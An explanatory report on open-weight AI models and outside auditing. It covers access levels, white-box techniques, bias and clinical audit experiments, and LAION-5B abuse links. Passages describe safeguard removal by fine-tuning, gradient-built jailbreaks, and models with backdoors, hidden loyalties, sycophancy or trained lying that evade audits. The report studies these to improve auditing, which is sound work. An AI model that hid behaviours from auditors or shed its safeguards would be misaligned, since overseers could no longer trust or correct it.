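# Do Open AI Models Improve Outside Evaluation, Inform Regulators and Limit Concentrated Power?

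## What is an open model, and what three benefits are claimed for it?

A modern AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs, such as the next word of a text or a picture that fits a caption, come close to what the developer wants. The weights and the fairly short code that runs them make up a working model, so anyone with a copy of the file has the model itself.

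An open-weight model, or open model for short, is one whose weights anyone can download. Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek are examples. A closed model's weights stay with its developer or a few chosen partners, and everyone else uses the model through a chat page or an API (an interface for sending inputs and receiving outputs). OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Advocates claim that publishing weights lets outsiders test models properly, gives regulators evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word, and keeps a small group from controlling a powerful technology.

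In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) also count a model as open if its weights are published, even if the developer withholds the training data and code and the licence forbids some uses. They concede that a two-way split between open and closed is crude, but they keep it because a developer gives up exclusive control over what happens to the model when it publishes the weights.

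### What a download allows

Someone who has downloaded a model can run it on their own machine without sending data to the developer or letting the developer see what they do. They can examine its internal workings, keep the same version for years, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and pass copies on. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning may make the model better at Thai or at reading medical notes, but it may also remove the developer's safeguards. Some safeguards can be removed with less effort. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that deleting a single line of code disables the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

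Some open models are free to download but expensive to run. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the strongest open models, needed at least eight of Nvidia's H100 processors even at reduced numerical precision. Those processors cost about $200,000, not including servers. Renting machines lowers the entry price, and a small model derived from DeepSeek's work ran on a personal computer. The word "open" therefore covers models that differ widely in how easy they are to use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that the ten most downloaded open models differ so much in capability and risk that one label for all of them is misleading.

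Developers cannot recall any open model once they have released it. A developer can ask hosting sites to take the file down, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies and can share them directly. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved case by case. Someone leaked them within about a week, and they have been public since. A developer also cannot fix the copies other people hold. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and Seger and colleagues point out that users often have a reason not to. Ordinary software updates make a program work better for its user, whereas a safety update to a model often removes something the model could do before. A developer that keeps its model closed can still open it later.

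Many people call all such models "open source", which is a stricter term. In software it has had a formal definition since 1998: anyone may read the source code, change it and distribute the result, for any purpose. Llama 2 fell short of that. Its licence barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using it freely and barred everyone from training other language models on its outputs, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, objected when Meta used the name. There is also a difficulty that software does not have. A program's source code is what its authors wrote, while a model's weights are the product of training data and training code that the developer may never show anyone. An open-source model, in the sense used here, comes with enough information about the data, enough code and enough legal freedom for others to study and rebuild it. GPT-J,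 whose makers published all its components, is an early example. Most well-known open models offer the weights and much less of the rest. (Seger and colleagues write "open-source" for any model whose weights and architecture are public, so their arguments concern open models generally.)

### Levels of access

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on what they can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) borrows three terms for types of access from software testing and adds a fourth, "outside-the-box". An audit here is a structured test of whether a model meets a stated standard, carried out by someone other than the developer.

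| Access | What the outsider has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Putting a thousand questions to a hosted chatbot and scoring the answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information | Seeing the probability the model gave to each possible next word |
| White-box | The weights, the internal activity and the ability to retrain | Fine-tuning a model to see whether a hidden ability comes back |
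| Outside-the-box | Facts about how the developer built the model and how people use it | Reading the training data or the results of internal safety tests |

The first three rows form a scale. Outside-the-box access is separate from that scale, since an auditor may have the developer's files without the model, or the reverse. Publishing the weights gives white-box access to everyone with the means to use it, but it gives outside-the-box access only if the developer publishes more than the weights. Casper and colleagues also describe an intermediate form, "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor may run any procedure on the weights but cannot copy them.

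### Where the claims come from

In one of two papers that set the terms of the debate, Seger and colleagues examined three benefits that open-source software is known for: outside evaluation, faster progress and distributed control. For each, they asked whether it carries over to highly capable AI models and whether a less risky measure could deliver it. For outside evaluation, they proposed measures such as letting only vetted auditors download models, giving researchers special APIs, and rewarding members of the public who report safety failures. For distributed control, they proposed citizens' assemblies, democratically chosen oversight boards and regulation. They concluded that publishing models had done more good than harm so far, but that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

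Kapoor and colleagues began from the other end, with five properties that set open models apart from closed ones:

1. More people can get at them.
2. Users can customise them more deeply.
3. Users can adapt and run them locally, on hardware of their own.
4. The developer cannot withdraw access.
5. The developer cannot reliably monitor or moderate use.

The paper attributes most of the benefits to the first three properties. Wider access lets researchers, auditors and journalists examine a model. Customisation lets people other than the developer decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. Together, access and customisation increase competition among those who build products on top of the models. Worries about misuse come largely from the last two properties, but customisation contributes because it lets users remove safeguards. The fourth property also has a benefit, because closed developers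 regularly retire old models, and a scientist who used one may then be unable to repeat the experiment.

Both papers treat information for regulators as part of transparency, not as a distinct benefit. It deserves separate consideration because what a regulator needs to know may differ from what an academic auditor can find.

### The three arguments

The case for outside evaluation runs roughly as follows.

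1. Developers' own tests miss faults that outsiders would catch.
2. Finding some of those faults takes white-box access.
3. If the weights are public, enough skilled outsiders will look, and someone will correct what they find.
4. No arrangement short of publication would give outsiders access as wide or as independent.
5. So publishing weights improves outside evaluation beyond what closed models allow.

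Premise 4, which Seger and colleagues' alternatives challenge, is the most open to dispute. If a developer can privately give vetted auditors the same access, the argument supports giving auditors access but not publishing the model. Advocates of open models reply that an auditor whom the developer chooses and can drop is less independent than an outsider who can download the model.

The argument about regulators needs different premises.

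1. To write and enforce sensible rules, a regulator must know what models can do and how they fail.
2. A regulator that learns this only from developers depends on parties with a stake in the answer.
3. Published weights let the regulator, or researchers it trusts, test a model without asking permission.
4. What such tests reveal is a substantial part of what the regulator needs to know.
5. So publishing weights makes regulators better informed.

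Premise 4 is again the doubtful step here. Kapoor and colleagues note that releasing weights does not guarantee transparency about where the training data came from, how much energy training used, who did the labour or what harm the model has since caused. A regulator may care more about those things than about anything in the weights. The fifth property on their list adds a complication, because even the developer of an open model may not know how people are using it.

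The third argument is about power, in two senses: control over AI, and control over other people by means of AI.

1. Control over capable AI brings economic and political power.
2. While a few developers keep the weights to themselves, they alone decide how the models behave, who may use them and at what price.
3. Once weights are public, others can run, alter and build on the model without the developer's consent.
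4. Enough of those others have the hardware, data and skill to make real use of that freedom.
5. They do not, on the whole, use it to gain power over everyone else.
6. So publishing weights reduces the concentration of power.

Critics have attacked premise 5, but the argument depends more on premise 4, which is also easier to doubt. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and Kapoor and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to openness, think open models are unlikely to make the markets for computing power and specialised chips less concentrated. Seger and colleagues add that a company that publishes a model may end up stronger, because outsiders improve the model for free, the company builds their improvements into its own products, and it gains a pool of recruits who already know its tools.

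### The case in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, an open model whose results rivalled those of leading American closed models, and officials in Washington were considering restrictions. On 24 July, a group of American companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging them not to impose any. The signatories argue that many independent researchers can find and fix weaknesses that a single developer would miss, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They also argue that competition from open models keeps the gains of AI from being concentrated in a few hands. They say little about regulators, except that open testing allows protections tied to demonstrated harms. They acknowledge that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified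 versions are hard to trace or reverse.

There were 25 signatories on the first day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three leading sellers of closed models, were not among them (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). The list later grew to about 270 names, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. By 27 July Anthropic was the only major laboratory missing, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. A day later Anthropic also came out against blanket bans (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*).

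Many of the signatories sell things that open models make more valuable. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, described their interests. Nvidia sells processors that run open models, and in March it announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years developing such models itself. Microsoft rents out computing power and, as a large shareholder in OpenAI, has reason to hedge. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that could not afford to train a large model from scratch. The closed laboratories also had a financial interest, since OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that depended on charging for access. These interests don't make the letter's arguments wrong, but they make the number of signatories weak evidence that the arguments are right.

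Later in the year, Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models, put forward a more guarded version. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make all three claims. They write that outsiders can check an open model for bugs, biases and gaps between what the developer promised and what the model does. They add that open weights widen the pool of evaluators to include regulators, civil society and researchers, and spread the capacity to develop, govern and profit from AI beyond a small set of countries and laboratories. They hold that the size of these benefits depends on how much the developer shares besides the weights, and that the benefits alone do not determine whether a particular model should be released.

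### Marginal risk

To settle that, one also has to know what harm the release could do. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. For example, an open model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but if a web search turns up the same information, the model's answer adds little risk.

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea of marginal risk into a six-step procedure. An analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add risk, estimates how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and states what remains uncertain or assumed. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six left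 some incomplete. They also applied the procedure to two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but this judgment was about the models of early 2024, and they expected it to need revising as models improved. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because fine-tuned open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and the harm was already well documented.

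The answer depends on the baseline, which changes as each released model becomes part of the existing technology against which analysts measure the next one. Each model in a series may therefore add very little risk while the total risk climbs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contains the same warning about small increases, and Tse and colleagues accordingly advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically as well as each model individually.

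## What can an auditor do with a model's weights that an API does not allow?

The argument that open models improve outside evaluation assumes that outsiders need the weights to find some faults. If queries were enough, publishing the weights would add little to outside scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access, in which evaluators can query a model but not inspect its weights, as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

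### Techniques that need the weights

Casper and colleagues write that an auditor with white-box access can use gradients to search for failures, study the model's internal activity, and fine-tune the model.

An auditor with only an API looks for failures by trying inputs. They can run a test set, write attacks by hand, or have a program vary its prompts and keep those that come closest to working. With the weights, the auditor can also compute a gradient, a list of numbers showing how much a small change in each part of the input would move the output towards a chosen failure. To test whether an image classifier can mistake a stop sign for something else, the auditor computes the gradient for every pixel, shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that makes the mistake more likely, and repeats. The picture may still look like a stop sign to a person when the classifier gets it wrong.

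Text is harder to search with gradients because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. Researchers either treat words as points on a continuous scale during the search, or use the gradient to shortlist word substitutions and then test those. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person or a black-box search would be very unlikely to find them. Casper and colleagues count prompts written by people among the most effective attacks on language models, and say that these prompts and gradient-based searches find different failures.

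The auditor can also change the model's internal activity without changing the text. Because that activity consists of numbers, the auditor can apply gradients to it directly. Some faults are easier to find this way, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a behaviour. A model that withstands these changes should also withstand hostile text, though when Casper and colleagues wrote, the evidence for this came mainly from image models.

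Gradient search on one model can also expose faults in another. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 by building them on an open model first, then trying them on the closed one. Open models can therefore improve the testing of closed models.

Studying a model's internal activity can help show that a fault is absent. Queries can show that a fault exists, but no finite number of them can rule it out unless the auditor makes further assumptions. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which might lead it to answer conservatives and liberals differently. With an API, the auditor can only collect answers and look for pandering. With the weights, the auditor can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity.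 If the probe fails, the model probably does not represent the user's politics and so can't be tailoring its answers to them. This is stronger evidence than a set of unbiased answers, but it is not proof, because a better probe might succeed.

Studying a model's internals can also help explain why it failed. Language models asked to justify an answer often give reasons that had little to do with how they produced it, and black-box explanation methods often misidentify which part of an input caused the result. If an auditor can trace a fault to particular components, the developer can try to repair them. Otherwise the developer's main option is to train the model on the examples it got wrong, which may leave the underlying problem in place. Casper and colleagues concede that the tools are imperfect and that nobody has thoroughly analyzed a large model.

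Fine-tuning reveals abilities that a model has but does not normally show. Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing the knowledge it would need to answer them. An auditor can test for this by training the model on a small set of examples in which it complies, then checking whether it can do what it previously refused to do. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid nearly all of a language model's safety training.

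A fine-tuning test is close to essential for an open model, since anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it too. The test also shows what would happen if a closed model's weights leaked. Developers can allow a version of this test through an API, as OpenAI did when it sold fine-tuning of GPT-3.5, but they then see the auditor's training data and can refuse to use it.

### Working on one's own copy

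Downloading a model has practical advantages even for an auditor who only wants to ask it questions. A hosted service may filter the model's inputs and outputs, so when a dangerous request fails, an auditor using the API can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter stopped the answer. A downloaded model has no such filter unless the auditor adds one. The downloaded file also never changes, so an unannounced update can't alter the results of a retest, as it can with a hosted model. And a developer that dislikes an auditor's findings can't stop the work by closing the auditor's account.

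An auditor who runs their own copy of the weights tests only the model, while most people use a product built on it. A company may serve the same weights behind its own filters and standing instructions, and testing the weights alone will not show how well those work.

An auditor's own copy of the weights also rules out one kind of cheating. A developer that knows which questions an auditor will ask can change those answers without fixing the fault. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how hard this is to catch. They trained 1,500 small yes-or-no classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer who, when asked about one case, sometimes returned the classifier's response to a similar case with the opposite answer. They then trained detectors to tell honest responses from swapped ones. Their score is the chance that a detector ranks a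 random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

Detectors that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Seeing the classifier's raw numerical score added 0.08 on average, seeing the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Even with all of this access, detection was far from certain on average. An auditor who runs the model themselves doesn't need to detect swapped answers, because the developer has no chance to swap them.

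### A bias audit with and without the weights

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) presents a practical test for bias based on a model's internal activity. The paper also applies the standard black-box test to the same models and tasks, so readers can see what access to the weights added.

For the black-box test, the auditor takes a set of cases and makes copies that differ only in the group attribute, such as gender. The bias score is a subtraction:

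*bias = average outcome with the attribute set to A − average outcome with the attribute set to B*

Zero means changing the attribute made no difference on average. The weakness is that the auditor has to decide which words carry the attribute. A model may ignore the word "female" and still react to a first name, job or phrase that it associates with women.

The white-box test acts on the association itself. At any layer, a language model's activity is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The test assumes that the model represents a concept such as gender as a direction in that space, so that moving the point one way makes the model treat the text as more feminine, and moving it the opposite way, as more masculine.

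To find the direction, Cyberey and colleagues gave each model sentences full of gendered words and stereotypes, and measured how far the model's predictions leaned towards female or male terms for each one. They subtracted the average internal activity on neutral sentences from the activity on each gendered sentence, then averaged the results, giving more weight to sentences with a stronger lean. This produced a steering vector, which they scaled so that strengths from −1 to 1 cover roughly the range of gender signal the model showed on a separate set of such sentences.

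The test then changes the model's activity as it reads a case:

*h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv*

Here *h* is the activity before the change and *h′* the activity after it. The vector *v̂* is the gender direction with a length of one, and *v* is the same direction after scaling. *ρ* is how far *h* already lies along that direction, measured from the neutral average, and *λ* is the strength the auditor chooses. The auditor removes whatever gender signal the model has derived from the text and adds back a known amount. At *λ* = 0 the model processes the text as if it had no gender signal, at 1 as if the signal were strongly feminine, and at −1 as if it were strongly masculine.

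The remaining layers then run as usual and produce an answer. The auditor repeats this at eleven strengths from −1 to 1 and fits a straight line to the answers. The slope of that line, called the sensitivity score, measures how much the answer changes for each unit of added femininity. If the rule is that gender must not affect the answer, the model passes when the slope is smaller than a threshold set in advance.

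#### One case: credit scoring

A German dataset describes 1,000 bank customers by 20 items each, such as savings, employment and credit history. Cyberey and colleagues turned each profile into text and asked the model to call the customer a "Good" or "Bad" credit risk. A profile might describe an applicant with less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings, between one and four years in the same job, and a past late repayment. The black-box test uses two copies of the profile, one listing the applicant's gender as "female" and the other as "male". In the white-box test, the profile lists gender as "unknown", and the auditor sets the gender inside the model. Both tests measure the probability the model assigns to "Bad" as a share of the combined probability of the two answers.

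With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the black-box score was −0.69, meaning that the probability the model assigned to "Bad" was on average 0.69 percentage points lower for women than for men with the same profile. Many auditors would have passed the model on that result. The white-box score was −5.11, meaning that the probability fell by about five points for each unit of added femininity.

The two numbers have different units, since one is a difference between two prompts and the other is a slope, and the range from −1 to 1 covers two units. They therefore don't show that the model is seven times as biased as it looked. The larger effect matters only if a real application could produce one of that size.

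Cyberey and colleagues replaced the gender line in the profiles with first names, using American birth records to see what share of each name's bearers were female. The models' internal gender signal for a name followed that share closely, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82. The table gives the gender bias scores in percentage points. A negative score means the model rated women as better risks.

| Model | Gender stated in the prompt | Steering, per unit of strength | Names almost exclusive to one sex |
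|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 or −1.78 | −1.17 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B (adapted for finance) | +1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

For Llama, strongly gendered names produced an effect close to the one steering indicated. For the finance model, the standard test got the direction wrong, while names gave the same direction as steering. For Qwen, steering found nothing that the standard test missed, though Cyberey and colleagues give two different black-box figures for that model. The effect depended heavily on the choice of names. Llama's score shrank from −4.26 to −1.26 when the set included names with up to a tenth of their bearers from the other sex.

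The name test is a black-box test, or nearly one, because anyone could run it through an API that returns the probabilities of the answers. An auditor who had thought of names at the start would have found the same bias without the weights. But the weights gave a reason to distrust the reassuring first result without having to guess that names would matter.

#### The other tasks and checks

The other three tasks were deciding criminal cases, admitting students to university and answering medical exam questions. Besides the general models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, Cyberey and colleagues tested versions adapted for law, finance and medicine. All had seven or eight billion weights. On the admissions and medical tasks, both methods found little bias in most models, which is some evidence that steering doesn't detect bias indiscriminately.

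In the criminal cases, the only evidence was something the defendant had said, either in African American English or in the English of most white Americans. In the black-box test, Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, convicted speakers of African American English 2.91 percentage points more often. Steering gave a score of 19.66, which dropped to 4.62 when Cyberey and colleagues derived the race vector from a different set of texts. They consider steering more robust because the direction of the bias stayed the same, whereas the black-box score changed from +2.91 to −14.70 when the prompt stated the defendant's race.

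That is true, but a score that falls by three quarters when the source texts change is a poor measure of size. All four models tested on this task also convicted less often when the prompt called the speaker black, the opposite of what steering indicated. The name experiment covered only credit scoring, so nothing comparable in the model's behaviour supports the figure of nearly 20 for Saul.

Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering changed the influence of other information about an applicant, such as credit history, in which case the slope would not measure gender alone. They calculated how much of the variation in the credit ratings came from each of the most influential other items, with and without the change in gender. Steering changed these shares the least, by at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.02 for changing the stated gender and up to 0.07 for adding names. Steering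 still depends on the model representing gender as a single straight direction, and some concepts are known not to take that form.

### The case for queries alone

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) asked what minimum access an auditor needs for an audit to be worthwhile. They considered access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the finished model. They argue that only access to the finished model can settle how a system behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. They conclude that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model.

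Cen and Alur also argue that queries expose no trade secrets and cost little to repeat, and that the same test works on models with quite different designs. They compare an AI hiring tool with a panel of human recruiters. The recruiters can hide their preferences while an auditor is watching, but the results of querying an AI system are, they write, "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice.

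The guarantee is too strong because it holds only if the auditor queries the same system everyone else uses and that system answers the auditor as it would anyone else. Cen and Alur leave the design of manipulation-proof audits to future work, and Cen later found in an experiment with Goyal and Ho that an auditor cannot detect swapped answers from yes-or-no outputs alone.

They have a stronger case when the standard concerns outcomes. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor compares the rates at which a tool selects people of different sexes and races. Those rates can be calculated from the tool's outputs, so queries should be enough if the auditor has a suitable set of applicants. Goyal and colleagues found a similar pattern with 1,650 small classifiers. When they estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions, looking inside the classifier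 reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest detectors.

The credit-scoring audit instead required that the model not rely on gender at all. So whether an auditor needs the weights depends partly on what the law or the client forbids. Cen and Alur also accept that queries can't show what a developer intended, whether it followed good practice, or how to put things right for someone the system has harmed.

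#### A blinded test on clinical models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how much an AI system can learn about a model by querying it. They trained models on records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. Each model used 25 facts about a patient to predict either death within six months or the combined outcome of death or dependency at six months. They trained four types of model for each outcome, which gave eight clean models, and then made three flawed copies of each, for 32 models in all.

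Every flawed copy had one of three faults. Some underestimated the risk for one group, such as patients above a certain age with a certain symptom. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the rest had a sudden jump in predicted risk at a point with no medical meaning. The faults were large. The first type, for example, lowered a predicted risk of 50% to about 27%.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could run calculations and ask for predictions, but it couldn't see inside the model and didn't know which copies had flaws. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%.

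False alarms were common. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems. A program could check 1,089 of them, and 60% of those failed the check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real features of the model that were too small to count, but for 15% of the checkable reports, Liu and Yang could not find the problem in the model at all. GPT-6 Astra also reported problems in 21 of its 24 runs on clean models, and those lists were longer on average than the ones for flawed models.

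When GPT-6 Astra found a planted flaw, it nearly always listed that flaw first. That helps someone who already knows the model is faulty. Someone who doesn't know would also have received a list for most of the clean models, and in 11 of those runs the first problem listed was not in the model. Liu and Yang recommend having a program check every report before a person reads it, which requires only more queries.

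The prompt also helped the auditor by naming the three types of flaw to look for. Liu and Yang, who knew these types and the list of established risk factors, wrote a short program that found all 24.

GPT-6 Astra had the weights in only six runs, all on the two clean neural networks. In each run it had to write a formula that reproduced the network's predictions. Its formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in those predictions when it had the weights and 94.7% when it did not. Neither network had a planted flaw, so this comparison cannot show whether the weights help an auditor find one.

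Liu and Yang's earlier paper, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), offers a better comparison. They trained small networks on simulated patients and planted a known relationship in some of the networks. When GPT-6 Astra could run calculations, it recovered the relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarm in 21 runs on networks without one. It did as well with queries alone as when it could also read the weights.

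Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65. GPT-6 Astra identified that group in all three runs with the weights and in all three without them. The only false alarm on an unbiased version of the network came in a run with the weights. Being able to calculate mattered, because without it the model's reading of raw weights became unreliable at about 3,500 weights.

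### From small predictors to language models

These results are good evidence about small predictors but weak evidence about large language models. The stroke models had 25 inputs, most of them yes-or-no facts, so an auditor can cover the possible inputs fairly well with a program that requests predictions in bulk. A language model accepts any text, and an auditor can try only a tiny part of what users might type. The largest network in the simulated study had 38,401 weights, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 200,000 times as many. Liu and Yang caution that their findings may not transfer even to other types of clinical model.

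Results from experiments on language models are more mixed. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to spot lies by four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights. They counted a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. On the scale where 0.5 is chance, detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to internal activity scored 0.90. Detectors that also used activity from one internal layer scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Adding more layers made almost no difference for most of the models.

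The advantage was largely confined to the type of lie in the training examples. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on types of lie that were not in those examples. On one of those types, deeper access lowered the score. A detector that uses the model's internals can fit one type of deception so closely that it misses others.

Faults that a model conceals are harder to find, and queries can miss them completely. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), a fixed set of query-only tests never detected a model's hidden loyalty to a politician unless the auditor already knew which politician.

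Having the weights doesn't guarantee success either. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) assembled 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An AI investigator questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best black-box tools, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 52–58%.

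Tools that used the model's internals did worse than that. On the group of models where they helped most, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On other groups they made little difference or lowered the rate, and one tool that steered the model towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%.

Two details weaken this result as evidence for API access. First, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes got useful evidence from a tool but failed to draw the right conclusion. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same tools. Second, the most successful black-box tool fed the audited model raw text without the usual chat formatting. An auditor with the weights can always do that, but an auditor using a hosted model can do it only if the developer's API permits it.

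In 2025, Marks and colleagues compared levels of access more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave teams of auditors different levels of access to a language model with a hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to an API did not. This is the result that most favours white-box access, but the sample of teams was small, and the successful team had the training data as well as the weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the weights would have been enough without the training data, which most open models lack.

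## What have outsiders found in open models, and were the faults fixed?

Experiments with planted faults show what an auditor can find under favourable conditions. The case for outside evaluation also depends on whether skilled outsiders examine real models and whether anyone fixes the faults they find.

Advocates take their confidence from open-source software. The July 2026 open letter that Microsoft (2026) hosts on its website says such software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". A user who spots a bug reports it, the maintainers correct the code, and everyone who installs the next version gets the fix. But even in software, outsiders sometimes don't examine the code. The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL, a free library that much of the web used for encryption, for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014.

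### Bias in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, was among the first open models to attract many outside auditors. In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues used two versions of it, and OpenAI's closed DALL·E 2, to generate portraits of people in about 150 occupations. The people in these portraits don't exist, so they have no true gender or ethnicity to record. The team therefore generated a second set of portraits from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and checked which of these the occupation portraits most resembled.

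An audit of portraits from three image generators found that all three under-represented marginalised groups. DALL·E 2 produced the least varied portraits, followed by Stable Diffusion 2 and then the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. The audit needed only queries, so the team could include DALL·E 2, a closed model.

Version 2 produced less variety than version 1.4, so upgrading did not fix the fault. OpenAI could change DALL·E 2 for every user at once, and in July 2022 it had announced a change meant to make the model's pictures of people more diverse. The audit still ranked DALL·E 2 last for variety, which shows that being able to deliver a fix to everyone does not guarantee that the fix works.

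### Abuse images in LAION-5B

A more serious finding came from Stable Diffusion's training data. LAION, a German non-profit, had published LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion web links to pictures with captions, and Stable Diffusion's makers trained the model on parts of that list. In 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had already found pornography, images of rape and racist slurs in an earlier, smaller list, LAION-400M.

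In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a list of links to pictures, contained links to child sexual abuse material. Each entry had a score for how likely the picture was to be unsafe. Thiel took links with high scores and used digital fingerprints to compare the pictures with databases of known abuse images. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. He considered this a significant undercount, partly because many of the links had stopped working.

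LAION took both lists offline that week. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking its links against lists held by child-protection organisations. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel's report had confirmed. LAION urged people who held the old list to switch to the new one, but could not make them.

Cleaning the list did not change the models already trained on it. A model does not store its training images as files that can be deleted, so the sure remedy is to train a new model on clean data. Stability AI had filtered out most sexual images before training Stable Diffusion 2, but many users disliked the result and stayed with version 1.5.

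Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless they had added safeguards. Eight months later, Runway, which had published version 1.5, removed it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and described the removal as a planned retirement of old research models. Other people had copies by then and could upload them again. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) still lists the Stable Diffusion 1 series among the image models that 2025 studies describe as common tools for making deepfakes.

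Thiel needed the training data for this audit and could not have used the weights instead. LAION had published its list, which few developers do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Some developers outside that group do publish their data, including a Swiss public consortium that released a national model's weights, data and training code together. But outsiders cannot do an audit like Thiel's on most open models.

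The LAION case also supports the claim that faults found in open releases can point to faults in closed systems. Google had disclosed that it trained the first version of Imagen, a closed image generator, partly on LAION-400M. Outsiders could not inspect Imagen, but they knew from the 2021 audit what sort of material it was trained on.

### Political censorship in Chinese models

Several of the most widely used open models come from China, where the law requires companies to filter political content. Auditors have tried to find out how much these models censor, and whether the censorship is in the weights or in a separate filter.

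Outsiders can detect refusals with queries alone. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals by several systems from July to September 2025. DeepSeek's refusals clustered on topics that are sensitive in China, but the pattern depended on the language of the prompt, so an audit in one language would have missed part of it. In English, DeepSeek more often refused prompts about free speech or liberalism in China, and in Chinese, prompts about the persecution of intellectuals or suffering under communist rule.

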